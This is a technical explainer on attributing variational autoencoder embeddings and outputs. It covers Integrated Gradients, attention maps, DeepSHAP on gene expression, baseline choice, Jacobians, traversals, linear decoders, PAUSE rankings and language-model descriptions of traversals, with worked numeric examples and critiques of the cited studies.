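The analyst first holds the trained network's weights constant and switches off dropout, which silences units at random during training and would make the scores vary between runs. She then chooses a coordinate j of the embedding and a baseline x′, and runs both the input x and the baseline through the encoder. A complete method must divide the whole difference μ_j(x) − μ_j(x′) among the features.

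Suppose the coordinate is μ = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 2), the input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The coordinate is 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the scores should sum to 2. For Integrated Gradients, the analyst could average the slopes at four points on the line from the baseline to the input, at ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞ of the way. The slopes are 0 at the first two points, where the ReLU is inactive, and 1 at the other two. The average slope is ½, so the scores are 3·½ = 1.5 and 1·½ = 0.5, which sum to 2. Gradient times input uses only the slope at the input and gives scores of 3 and 1, which sum to twice the correct total.

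If the target is the sampled coordinate, z_j = μ_j + σ_j·ε, the analyst keeps ε fixed within each run and averages the scores over many draws. For a linear attribution method,

score for z_j = score for μ_j + ε · (score for σ_j)

Because ε averages to zero, the average score over draws equals the score for μ_j, which a single run on μ_j would have given. This does not hold for the average of the absolute scores. For example, a feature with a score of 0 for μ_j and 0.5 for σ_j has an average signed score of 0 but an average absolute score of about 0.4.

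### Attention maps for images

*Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (Liu et al., CVPR 2020) presents a method similar to Grad-CAM, which explains image classifiers. The method computes gradients at a convolutional layer of the encoder instead of continuing back to the pixels. The layer consists of channels, each a small grid of numbers that records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each place in the image.

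Liu and colleagues encode the image, sample z, and compute the gradient of one coordinate z_j with respect to every number in the layer. They average the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel:

α_k = (1/T) · Σ_pq ∂z_j/∂A_k(p,q)

Here A_k(p,q) is the value of channel k at row p and column q, and T is the number of positions. The map for the coordinate is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

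M_j = ReLU( Σ_k α_k·A_k )

The mean of the maps over all coordinates gives one map for the whole embedding.

This procedure can miss the position with the largest effect on a coordinate. Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, with the values (3, 0) in the first channel and (0, 4) in the second, and the coordinate is the sum of the first channel minus the sum of the second, 3 − 4 = −1. The channel weights are 1 and −1, so the weighted sum is (3, −4), and setting the negative value to zero gives the map (3, 0). The map highlights the first position, although the second has the larger effect. If the encoder had learned the same coordinate with the opposite sign, which the generator could undo without any loss, the map would be (0, 4) and highlight the second position instead. The map's values don't sum to the coordinate in either case.

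Averaging a channel's gradients over positions also loses information. If a coordinate rises when a pattern appears on the left and falls when it appears on the right, the gradients can cancel, and the channel disappears from the map. This matters for a VAE, whose coordinates often have to record where an object is.

### Finding defects in images

Liu and colleagues tested the maps on anomaly localisation. They trained a VAE on normal images only, gave it an abnormal image, and checked whether the map highlighted the abnormal part. With a VAE trained on handwritten 1s, for example, the map of a 7 highlighted its horizontal bar. For this task they replaced the sampled coordinate with the sum of the means, s = Σ_j μ_j(x), and computed a single map from the gradients of s.

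They evaluated the maps by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. On UCSD Ped1, videos of a walkway where cars and bicycles count as anomalies, the maps reached 0.89, 0.92 and 0.91, depending on the convolutional layer. Subtracting the VAE's reconstruction from the image reached 0.86.

The larger test used MVTec-AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of objects and textures in which people have marked the defects pixel by pixel. The VAE's embedding had 32 numbers. The baselines were the methods in the benchmark's original 2019 paper, including two autoencoders that detect defects by their reconstruction error. The table gives the AUC for ten of the 15 categories.

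| Category | Attention maps | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Leather | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Cable | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hazelnut | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Screw | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bottle | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Pill | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Zipper | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Tile | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Wood | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Capsule | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Liu and colleagues described their results as state of the art and reported better scores than rival methods on most object categories. But their maps were clearly worse on several others, and the comparison is now several years old. A high AUC also doesn't mean that a map outlines the defect sharply. At the best threshold, the overlap between the highlighted region and the marked defect (intersection divided by union) was 0.44 for hazelnuts and 0.18 for cables.

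These results show that the encoder's gradients carry information about where a defect is. They are weaker evidence that the maps explain the embedding, partly because the target is the sum of the means. Training on normal images draws their embeddings towards zero, so an abnormal image's embedding should lie unusually far from zero. The sum doesn't measure that distance, since an image with means (4, −4) has the same sum as one with means (0, 0). It also gives every coordinate's gradient the same weight, whereas a target such as ½Σ_j μ_j² would weight each gradient by μ_j, so that the unusual coordinates dominated the map. Liu and colleagues also suggest sampling from the difference between the normal images' distribution and the test image's, but apart from the sampling noise this only reverses the sign of the gradients, because the normal images' mean is a constant.

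The test also compares the map with a person's drawing of the defect, although an explanation should match what the encoder computes. If an encoder ignored a scratch, a correct map would leave the scratch blank and get a low AUC. A map that only highlighted strong edges could get a high AUC on a smooth surface. The AUC also scores a single map for the whole embedding, so it doesn't measure whether the map for an individual coordinate explains that coordinate.

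### Using the maps in training

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used the maps of separate coordinates to improve disentanglement. They added a penalty for overlap between the maps of two coordinates, M and N:

overlap = 2 · Σ min(M_pq, N_pq) / Σ (M_pq + N_pq)

The overlap is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no pixel. For the maps (3, 0) and (1, 2), it is 2·1/6, or about 0.33. The penalty was added to FactorVAE, a VAE whose training already pushes the coordinates towards statistical independence.

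The dataset was dSprites, which contains 737,280 black-and-white images of simple shapes generated from known factors such as position and size. The best disentanglement score was about 0.90 with the penalty and 0.82 without it, at a similar reconstruction error. Another variant, β-VAE, reached 0.73. The penalty therefore seems to be a useful training signal, although these are best scores and don't show how much results vary between runs.

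The gain is harder to interpret as evidence about the maps. Each dSprites image contains a single shape, so the shape's position and size depend on the same pixels. Correct maps for two perfectly disentangled coordinates would therefore overlap, but the penalty discourages overlap. Attri-VAE, a later model with supervised coordinates, reuses the maps.

### Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on gene expression

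A coarse map is of little use for gene expression, because the input has no spatial layout to average over and biologists want a score for each gene. Researchers therefore attribute μ_j(x) all the way back to the input. *XOmiVAE* (Withnell, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2018 version of DeepProfile, a VAE for cancer data, used Integrated Gradients to do this. *Deep profiling of gene expression across 18 human cancers* (2024) describes the project's later expansion to 50,211 expression profiles. *Mining influential genes based on deep learning* applies DeepLIFT to an ordinary autoencoder that compresses about 22,000 expression values to 100, and uses the scores to choose a small set of genes from which to predict the rest.

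Withnell and colleagues used DeepSHAP. *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction* explains that this is equivalent to running DeepLIFT against several reference inputs and averaging the scores. Their VAE, trained on 9,081 tissue samples covering 33 tumour types, compressed 58,043 expression features to 128 coordinates. In the supervised version, a classifier predicted the tumour type from the means μ, and its error was part of the training loss. They modified DeepSHAP to explain either the classifier's output or one of the 128 coordinates.

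In this supervised model, the top genes for a coordinate depended on which samples were explained. For coordinate 42, they were mainly immune-response genes in lung tumours and mainly blood-circulation genes in breast tumours. This can happen in any nonlinear encoder, because its slopes change with the input. A VAE coordinate may therefore have no single gene list, unlike a PCA component, which has one loading per gene for all samples.

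Coordinate 78 shows why a ranking should be reported with its scores. Its values differed strongly between male and female samples, and DeepSHAP placed *XIST*, a gene that helps switch off one X chromosome, among the top five genes. Withnell and colleagues took this as a sign that the coordinate had captured sex. But *XIST* came fourth with a score of 0.00030, behind three genes on other chromosomes with 0.00031 each. These scores are so close that someone who didn't already know the coordinate separated samples by sex would have had little reason to pick out *XIST*.

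They also compared attribution methods by how well the scores for the classifier's predictions recovered genes already linked to each cancer. The average AUC was 0.795 for DeepSHAP, 0.776 for gradient times input and 0.533 for the plain gradient. Most of the improvement over the plain gradient therefore came from multiplying it by the input. The difference between DeepSHAP and gradient times input is small compared with the variation between tumour types, which had a standard deviation of about 0.07.

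### The baseline

All these methods compare the input with a baseline, and there is no settled choice of baseline for an encoder. For other kinds of network, *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* compares tumours with the median of normal samples, and *Modeling nascent transcription from chromatin landscape and structure with CLASTER* uses an average of 256 samples.

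Suppose a coordinate is μ = x_A + 2·x_B, where x_A and x_B are the expression levels of two genes, and a tumour has levels (8, 6). The coordinate is linear, so all complete methods give the same attributions once the baseline is fixed.

| Baseline | Levels of A and B | Change in μ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Average of all samples | 5, 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
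| Normal tissue | 2, 7 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Gene B ranks first when the baseline is zero, and gene A ranks first when it is the average sample. When the baseline is normal tissue, gene B lowers the coordinate, because the tumour expresses less of it than normal tissue does. The last row suits a biologist who wants to know what distinguishes the tumour from healthy tissue. The first row compares the tumour with a cell in which neither gene is active, and such a cell may not exist.

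Withnell and colleagues measured how the choice of reference affects the explanation of the classifier's breast cancer predictions. They compared the tumours first with random training samples from all tissues, and then with normal breast tissue. The two comparisons shared only 25 of their top 50 genes. With random samples as the reference, genes typical of any breast tissue can get high scores because they distinguish breast cancer from the other tumours.

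They also used the reference to explain how two groups differ in the embedding of an unsupervised VAE. They used a statistical test to pick the coordinate that best separated two subtypes of breast cancer, luminal B and basal-like. They then explained the value of this coordinate, number 100, for luminal B samples with basal-like samples as the reference. The top genes overlapped with known gene sets related to the oestrogen receptor, which luminal B tumours have and basal-like tumours lack. *Autosurv* applies the same idea to survival, using DeepSHAP to find the coordinates that best account for the difference in predicted risk between high- and low-risk patients, and then the genes that account for the difference in those coordinates.

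Averaging scores over several references can give a different result from using the average reference as a single baseline. For example, the function f from the first section rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With the input x = 2 and the references 0 and 2, f changes by 1 and 0, so the average score is ½. The average reference is 1, where f has already reached its maximum, so the score against it is 0.

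In *Explaining Black Box with visual exploration of Latent Space*, Bodria, Rinzivillo and colleagues (2022) trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on data about 1,310 Titanic passengers, with a classifier's prediction as an additional input. Each feature's Shapley values for the two coordinates form an arrow. Placed end to end, the arrows lead from the baseline, which is the average passenger's point, to the point of the passenger being explained, so a user can see which features moved the point and in which direction.

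They advise users to move a point by changing a feature according to its arrow. If the average age is 40 and an age of 80 has a score of 0.6, they expect a score of 0 at age 40 and a negative score at age 20. This reasoning is safe only where the encoder is roughly linear. If the coordinate depended on the square of the distance from 40, ages 20 and 80 would both have positive scores.

### The spread that μ leaves out

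Attributing μ_j alone leaves out the encoder's other output, the spread σ_j. Consider an encoder with μ = x_1 and σ = e^(−x_2), the input (1, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). The scores for μ are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, although the second feature reduces σ from 1 to about 0.14. Without this reduction, the noise in the sampled z would be as large as the shift in μ, so the shift would be hard to detect from the z that the generator receives.

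The divergence from the prior includes both effects. At this input it is about 2.0, and Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 of it to the first feature and 1.5 to the second. An analyst who suspects that some features mainly affect the encoder's certainty can attribute log σ_j as a second target. The scores for μ_j still correctly explain what moved the centre of the distribution.

### Averaging over a cohort

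A biologist usually wants one ranking of genes for a group of patients, so researchers average each gene's scores over samples. Withnell and colleagues average absolute values so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. This finds genes with large effects but discards the direction of those effects. For example, it gives an average of 2 both to a gene that scores 2 in every patient, which might mark the whole group, and to a gene that scores 2 in half the patients and −2 in the other half, which splits the group in two.

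Signed scores can cancel out when they are averaged over the same samples used to compute the baseline. For a linear encoder, feature i has the score w_ij·(x_i − m_i), and the deviations from the mean m_i sum to zero, so every gene's average score is exactly zero, however important the gene is. Signed averages are more useful for comparing groups, such as luminal B and basal-like tumours. Reporting a signed average for each group beside the absolute average would show both direction and size.

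Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez (2026), in *Deep Learning‐Based Multimodal Fusion of Whole‐Slide Images and RNA Sequencing*, rely on absolute values throughout. They studied glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, with two ordinary autoencoders. One compressed about 48,000 expression values per patient to 30 coordinates, and the other did the same for features of microscope images. To rank the genes, they took the absolute value of gradient times input, averaged it over the patients, and summed it over the coordinates:

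importance of gene g = Σ_j average over patients of | x_g · ∂z_j/∂x_g |

They kept the 30 genes with the highest totals and described them as most responsible for shaping the embedding. Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, which in their rescaled data is each gene's lowest expression level. With a slope of 1, a gene near 0.9 in almost every patient therefore scores about 0.9, while a gene spread evenly between 0 and 1 scores 0.5 on average, even though it does much more to separate the patients.

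Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez aimed to characterise two groups of patients, which they found by clustering the combined embedding. Median survival was 454 days in the large group and 138 days in the small one, which had only eight patients. The importance score produces one list for the whole cohort, so it can't show which genes distinguish the groups. The genes they discuss as markers of poor prognosis, such as *NCSTN*, came from a separate filter on the expression data that uses no attribution. They present the groups as hypotheses that need validation in other patients.

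Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XOmiVAE-Inspired Transcriptomic Analysis of Chronic Pruritus of Unknown Origin*, replaced attribution altogether. They studied chronic itch without a known cause in 12 skin samples, four each from patients with this condition, patients with atopic dermatitis (eczema) and healthy people. Their VAE had four coordinates and a classifier, as in *XOmiVAE*. They report that DeepSHAP could not run on their implementation and that gradient-based attribution is unstable in such a small cohort.

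The substitute score used by Zou and colleagues combines the encoder's weights with the correlation between gene and coordinate and the difference in the gene's expression between groups. They then added evidence from pathways and standard expression tests, which gave a list of 201 genes. The score has no baseline and no completeness property. A gene can rise in the ranking because its expression differs between patients and controls, which can be found without a VAE. A gene that the encoder barely uses can also correlate with a coordinate because its expression rises and falls with that of a gene the encoder does use. Zou and colleagues warn that their rankings should not be compared with DeepSHAP values.

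They tested the list unusually thoroughly, by repeating the whole analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The median overlap with the original list (shared genes divided by all genes in either list) was 0.11. Only six genes appeared in at least 80% of the repeats, and one of those was not on the original list. The two highest-ranked genes, *BHLHE40* and *NRP2*, each appeared in more than 95%. Each repeat also refitted the VAE, so the instability may come from the embedding as much as from the score.

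As a further check, Zou and colleagues trained three simpler classifiers on the same data and ranked the genes by SHAP values. None of the top 100 genes from any of the three was among the 201 identified from the VAE. The list therefore has no support from outside the VAE analysis, and the researchers call these gene-level results the weakest evidence in their study. The mismatch doesn't show that the list misdescribes the VAE, because the simpler models might have relied on other genes that predict the diagnosis equally well.

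## Attributing the output to the embedding through the generator

Attribution through the encoder explains only how an input produced its embedding. To explain how the generator uses that embedding, the analyst attributes each feature of the generated data to the embedding's coordinates. The result is a table with one row for each output feature and one column for each coordinate.

### The Jacobian

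The simplest such table is the generator's Jacobian, J, which contains the derivative of each output feature with respect to each coordinate:

J_ij = ∂x̂_i/∂z_j

Column j of the Jacobian shows how fast each output feature changes when coordinate j increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In PCA, this column contains the loadings of component j. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) notes that the Jacobian of any linear decoder is fixed and consists of the decoder's weights. The Jacobian of a nonlinear decoder depends on z.

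For the generator x̂ = (2z_1, z_1·z_2), the slope of the second output with respect to z_1 is z_2, so it depends on the embedding.

| Embedding | Column for z_1 | Column for z_2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (1, −3) | 2, −3 | 0, 1 |

Increasing z_1 raises the second output in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it in the third. If the outputs were genes, a list of the genes that z_1 affects would hold only near the embedding where the analyst computed it. The slope of the second output with respect to z_1 averages 0 over the three embeddings, so a signed average would hide the effect.

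The calculation takes little compute because embeddings are short. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L₁ Regularization* (2021) estimates the Jacobian by raising one coordinate at a time by a small amount, running the generator, and dividing the change in the output by the step size. The compute needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates, and the paper's models have ten.

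The output side of the table can still be very long. In *Decoder decomposition for the analysis of the latent space of nonlinear autoencoders*, Mo, Traverso and Magri (2024) shorten it for data on turbulent air flow by describing the generator's output by its principal components instead of its separate grid points. They rank the embedding coordinates by the generator's average sensitivity to them. This works well for air flow because researchers know what the leading components represent. For example, in pressure measurements behind a blunt body in a wind tunnel, the third component corresponds to a pulsation of the vortex core. The analyst can therefore keep the coordinates that drive a known structure and filter out the rest.

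### Traversal

In a traversal, the analyst moves one coordinate over a wide range, holds the others fixed, and inspects the outputs. The difference between the two ends is the sum of all the small changes along the way:

g(z with z_j = b) − g(z with z_j = a) = ∫ₐᵇ J_j dz_j

where g is the generator and J_j is column j of the Jacobian. A traversal can therefore reveal an effect that the Jacobian misses at a single point. For the generator x̂ = z², the slope at z = 0 is zero, but moving z from 0 to 2 changes the output by 4.

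In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) use traversals to show what their model has learned from photographs of faces. The model is a normalizing flow, a network that can run in both directions and so serves as both encoder and generator. For each coordinate, they generate one image with the coordinate at −4 and another with it at 4, keeping all other coordinates at 0, and subtract one image from the other. Some coordinates, such as those for head pose, change the whole image, while others, such as those for gaze direction, change only a few pixels.

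Comparing only the outputs at −4 and 4 can be misleading. A standard normal coordinate lies beyond ±4 only about once in 16,000 draws, so the images there may look unlike anything in the data. The outputs at the two ends can also be equal even though the output changes between them. For example, if x̂ = z², both ends give 16 and the difference is zero, but intermediate images would show the output falling to 0 and rising again.

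*3D-Var Data Assimilation using a Variational Autoencoder* (2023) applies traversal to a VAE for weather data and shows that the effect of a step also depends on the coordinate's starting value. Raising a coordinate by 1 and lowering it by 1 do not produce exactly opposite changes in the weather field.

Traversing one coordinate at a time can also miss effects that depend on two coordinates changing together. In the generator x̂ = (2z_1, z_1·z_2), the second output is 0 at the embedding (0, 0) and 3 at (1, 3). Starting from (0, 0), moving only z_1 to 1 or only z_2 to 3 leaves this output at 0. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both account for the whole change by assigning 1.5 to each coordinate, but the scores alone are not enough to tell that the change depends on both coordinates moving together.

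Some researchers design the decoder to prevent such interactions. Mo and colleagues compare an ordinary autoencoder with one that has a separate decoder for each coordinate and adds up their outputs, so the effect of moving one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. With embeddings of the same length, this design reconstructs the flow less accurately because it cannot represent interactions between coordinates.

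### A linear decoder

Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, restrict the generator further. They start from scVI, a VAE for single-cell gene expression, keep its nonlinear encoder, and replace the neural network in its decoder with a weighted sum:

μ_g = Σ_j w_gj·z_j

where μ_g is the expression level of gene g. The Jacobian is now the same for every cell, so the weight w_gj is a loading that a biologist can read directly. They call the model a linearly decoded VAE, or LDVAE.

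The scvi-tools tutorial *Linearly decoded VAE* fits a model with ten coordinates to 7,865 blood cells and 1,000 genes. The antibody gene *IGHM* has a loading of 0.96 on coordinate Z_3, so raising Z_3 by 1 adds 0.96 to the gene's weighted sum. On Z_9, the largest positive loadings include *LYZ* and *S100A9*, which are typical of monocytes, and the largest negative ones include *CD3D* and *CD3G*, which are typical of T cells. A biologist could reasonably guess that Z_9 separates these two cell types. The tutorial warns that the coordinates are not ordered as they are in PCA, so Z_0 need not explain more variance than Z_1.

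Svensson and colleagues fitted a model with 20 coordinates to 125,775 cells from mouse embryos. Coordinate 2 drove *Pou5f1* and *Tdgf1*, two genes important in the epiblast, the tissue from which the embryo's body develops. Coordinate 17 drove haemoglobin genes, which are active in developing red blood cells. Fitting the model to a second dataset of almost two million cells took less than an hour.

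However, every variant of the linear decoder tested had a higher reconstruction error than the ordinary VAE. Suppose three genes have the levels a, b and a·b. A nonlinear generator can reconstruct all three from two coordinates, a and b, by multiplying them to get the third. A linear generator needs a third coordinate for the product, which the nonlinear encoder can supply if the embedding has room for it. With only two coordinates, a linear generator loses some of the variation. *siVAE* reports that a model with a nonlinear decoder performs better than LDVAE.

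### Ranking coordinates by the error they remove

Loadings show what each coordinate does, but not which coordinates to examine first. *PAUSE* ranks the coordinates by treating them as players in a cooperative game, where the reward is the reduction in reconstruction error relative to a baseline embedding z′, such as all zeros or the dataset's average embedding.

Suppose the data have one feature with value x = 4, the generator is x̂ = z_1 + z_2, and the embedding is (z_1, z_2) = (3, 1). An absent coordinate stays at its baseline of 0.

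| Coordinates present | x̂ | Squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| z_1 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| z_2 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| both | 4 | 0 | 16 |

If z_1 is added first, it removes 15. If it is added second, it removes 16 − 7 = 9. Its Shapley value is the average, 12. For z_2 the two reductions are 7 and 1, which average 4. The Shapley values sum to 16, the whole reduction, whereas the reductions from each coordinate alone, 15 and 7, sum to 22 because either coordinate can remove some of the same error.

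Exact Shapley values are infeasible for 200 coordinates, so Janizek and colleagues use the Aumann-Shapley value, a continuous version that leads to the same formula as Integrated Gradients. With the sign chosen so that a helpful coordinate gets a positive score, it is

A_j = −(z_j − z′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ(z′ + α(z − z′))/∂z_j dα,  where ℓ(z) = ‖x − g(z)‖²

In the example, the error along the path is (4 − 4α)², and its slope in either coordinate averages −4. The scores are therefore 3·4 = 12 and 1·4 = 4, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods agree here because the error is a quadratic function of the coordinates, but they can differ when the generator is nonlinear.

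The scores for one sample sum to the reduction in that sample's error, and their averages over the dataset sum to the reduction in the average error. For PCA, with the mean as the baseline, component j reduces each sample's squared error by z_j². The average of z_j² is the component's eigenvalue, so PAUSE ranks PCA components in their usual order.

Janizek and colleagues average the signed scores, arguing that cancellation is not a problem because more information should never increase the error. This is not always true. If the embedding in the example were (5, −1), the reconstruction would still be 4, but using z_2 alone would raise the error from 16 to 25. The Shapley values would be 20 for z_1 and −4 for z_2. A coordinate that corrects another's overshoot can therefore rank last, even though removing it would make the reconstruction worse.

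### A VAE with one module for each pathway

PAUSE can rank the coordinates of any autoencoder, but the ranking is more useful when we know what the coordinates represent. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply PAUSE mainly to the pathway module VAE (pmVAE), an existing design in which each coordinate belongs to a known biological pathway (a group of genes that work together in one process).

The design sets many of the network's connections to zero. In the encoder's first layer, each gene connects only to the modules of the pathways it belongs to. In later layers, units connect only to units in the same module. The decoder has the same structure in reverse, and the modules' outputs add up to the reconstruction. Each module is a small nonlinear autoencoder for its own genes. Besides the usual VAE loss, training includes a reconstruction error for each pathway's genes, weighted to compensate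 for differences in pathway size.

A biologist can tell from the pathway's name which genes can influence a coordinate, but not which of them do. To measure each gene's influence, PAUSE's second attribution applies Integrated Gradients from the genes to the coordinate and averages the absolute scores over the samples. This attribution uses the encoder, whereas the ranking of coordinates uses the decoder.

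One example comes from Jurkat cells, a line of human T cells, some of which had been stimulated with antibodies. The module for T-cell receptor signalling had four coordinates, and the same two genes, *PTPRC* and *PTPN22*, ranked highest for all of them. The signed scores for individual cells distinguished the first two coordinates, which a ranking by absolute scores would have made look alike. The first coordinate rose with *PTPRC* and fell with *PTPN22*, so the two contributions cancelled in cells that expressed both genes. The second coordinate fell with either gene, and only it separated stimulated from unstimulated cells (p = 3.4×10⁻¹⁰, compared with p = 0.34 for the first).

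Pathway databases are incomplete, so Janizek and colleagues also tested a module connected to all genes. They used blood cells, some stimulated with interferon-β, a signalling protein of the immune system, and left the interferon pathways out of the model. The top 50 genes for each coordinate of the extra module were enriched for interferon-related pathways. When they instead left out a pathway involved in cell division, which they expected to be irrelevant, the top genes showed no significant enrichment. This suggests that the extra module captures missing sources of variation if they are large enough to matter.

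### Two benchmarks of the ranking

Janizek and colleagues tested the ranking of pathways in two ways. In the imputation benchmark, they replaced coordinates with an uninformative average value, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how fast the reconstruction error rose. In the retraining benchmark, they trained new models with only the top-ranked pathways and recorded how fast the error fell as they added more. They summarised each curve by the area under it, which for a good ranking should be large in the first benchmark and small in the second.

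They used three single-cell datasets, with ten splits into training and test data for each.

| Dataset | Cells | Genes | Pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, with or without interferon-β | 13,576 | 979 | 200 |
| Mouse intestinal cells, with or without a roundworm infection | 5,951 | 2,000 | 129 |
| Jurkat cells, with or without antibody stimulation | 1,288 | 2,139 | 341 |

The comparison included four other rankings:

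- how well a logistic regression on the coordinate distinguishes treated from untreated cells
- the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior
- the learned scale of the coordinate
- a random order

PAUSE beat all four on both benchmarks and all three datasets, with p = 7.81×10⁻³ after correction for multiple comparisons. The result was the same on three further datasets.

With ten pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give is 2/1,024, and multiplying it by four for the four rivals gives 7.81×10⁻³. PAUSE therefore won in every split, but the p-value depends almost entirely on the number of splits and does not measure the size of its lead. Splits of the same dataset also share most of their cells, so they are not ten independent replications.

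Both benchmarks also measure reconstruction error, the quantity that PAUSE divides among the coordinates. As expected, then, PAUSE outperforms logistic regression, whose ranking is based on differences between groups of cells. The retraining benchmark is the harder test, because a new model could have used other pathways to compensate for a missing one.

The most informative comparison is with the divergence from the prior, which also needs no labels. It did quite well on an unconstrained VAE without pathway modules, although PAUSE was still significantly better. This is consistent with how a VAE trains, because the loss penalises divergence, so a coordinate with a large divergence should be useful to the generator. In pmVAE, the extra error for each pathway probably weakens this link, because it rewards a module for reconstructing its own genes even if other modules already do.

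In an autoencoder with a linear decoder, PAUSE also beat ranking coordinates by the size of their decoder weights. A coordinate can have large weights and still contribute little because it hardly varies. This autoencoder was not a VAE, so no prior fixed the scale of its coordinates. Halving a coordinate and doubling its weights would leave the output unchanged but move the coordinate up the weight-based ranking.

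PAUSE takes little time compared with training. On a dataset of 11,982 cells with 203 pathways, training took 13.3 minutes on average, PAUSE took 22.5 seconds and logistic regression took 1.3 seconds.

### Large sources of variation and relevant ones

A high PAUSE score means that a pathway helps reproduce the data, which may not be what the biologist wants to explain. In the stimulated blood cells, PAUSE and logistic regression agreed on several of the top ten pathways, including interferon alpha/beta signalling. Interferon gamma signalling was in the top ten only for logistic regression. It distinguished treated from untreated cells but accounted for little of the overall variation. In the intestinal cells, PAUSE gave a low rank to a pathway for presenting antigens to the immune system, although antigen presentation is a plausible response to the infection. Janizek and colleagues recommend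 using both rankings when labels are available.

They also applied PAUSE to brain tissue that several studies of Alzheimer's disease had collected after death. The embedding of an ordinary pmVAE mostly separated the samples by study, so they added the study as an input to each module. The top pathway was oxidative phosphorylation, by which cells produce most of their energy. Four of the top 20 genes for its leading coordinate encode parts of mitochondrial complex I, a group of proteins involved in this process.

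To test this finding, Janizek and colleagues used worms that produce human amyloid-β, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease, and become paralysed as it accumulates. Reducing the activity of any of 13 complex I genes delayed the paralysis, which supports a role for complex I in amyloid toxicity. The result is weaker evidence for the ranking, because the comparison did not include worms with suppressed genes from low-ranked pathways. It included only worms given an empty control treatment and worms with a suppressed gene already known to matter.

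### Describing a traversal in words

When coordinates have no pathway names, someone has to look at the traversals and describe them. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024; published at the CIKM conference in 2025) uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, to do this.

For a VAE, they generate images with one coordinate set to −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 and the others held fixed, then ask the language model to describe the pattern of change. The prompt includes a hint based on the VAE's design. If its training encourages disentanglement, for instance, they show the language model two rows of images, generated with different values of another coordinate, and tell it that both rows show the same change. The hint helps it ignore differences caused by the other coordinates.

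The method prompts the language model with the same question several times. The certainty score is the average similarity between pairs of answers, so three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would score 0.7. If the score is at least 0.2617, the method returns the answer most similar to the others. Otherwise it returns "No clear explanation". Zhu and colleagues chose this threshold because it best matched three human annotators' judgements of whether the images showed a clear pattern.

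The annotators also wrote descriptions, which served as the reference. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model was GPT-4o, and the generative model was β-TCVAE, a VAE trained for disentanglement.

| Images | GPT-4o alone | Method without the hint | Method without the certainty check | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
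| 3DShapes (simple objects in a room) | 5.5 | 5.4 | 17.0 | 25.4 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 11.1 | 6.1 | 22.0 | 29.9 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 12.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the hint. The certainty check helps on two datasets and lowers the score on the third. The method also improves the descriptions of two other language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though usually by less.

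The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because the annotators saw the same prompts, including the hint, when they wrote the reference descriptions. GPT-4o on its own had to match these descriptions without that information. Zhu and colleagues also set the threshold on the datasets they used for evaluation. They concede that GPT-4o could not identify intricate facial features, positions or orientations. Position and orientation account for three of the five factors that vary in dSprites.

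A high certainty score shows only that the answers agree. If hair colour and skin tone change together in a traversal, the language model may mention only hair colour every time, and the incomplete description would still score highly. A description of a few traversals also does not establish that the coordinate has the same effect at other embeddings, where the Jacobian may differ.

### Important coordinates without a name

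A coordinate can rank high and still have no meaning that anyone can describe. Zhu and colleagues allow for this with their "No clear explanation" answer. Galperin and Köthe rank the coordinates of their face model by entropy, a measure of how strongly the data vary along a coordinate. Between the coordinates for recognisable features and those that contain only noise, they found "generic" ones that produce wave-like patterns in regions such as the background. These patterns help represent the image but don't correspond to anything a person would name.

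Reconstruction error can favour such coordinates because it counts every pixel equally. Suppose a coordinate for background texture corrects 5,000 pixels by 0.1 each, and a coordinate for gaze direction corrects 50 pixels by 0.5 each. The first reduces the squared error by 5,000·0.01 = 50, and the second by 50·0.25 = 12.5. The texture coordinate scores four times as high, although a person would find the gaze coordinate much easier to describe.

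## Why encoder and generator explanations disagree after joint training

In PCA, explaining a component through the encoder gives the same loadings as explaining it through the generator. This need not hold for a VAE. *siVAE*, a paper on a VAE that learns its own loadings, reports that attributions computed on a VAE's encoder disagreed strongly with those computed on the decoder of the same trained model.

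### A VAE with built-in loadings

siVAE (short for scalable, interpretable VAE) compresses a table of gene expression in two directions. One encoder takes a row of the table, which holds all the genes of one cell, and outputs an embedding z_c for that cell, as in an ordinary VAE. A second encoder takes a column, which holds one gene's expression across the training cells, and outputs an embedding v_f for that gene. Both embeddings have the same length. Each passes through its own decoder, and the dot product of the two results is the predicted expression of gene f in cell c.

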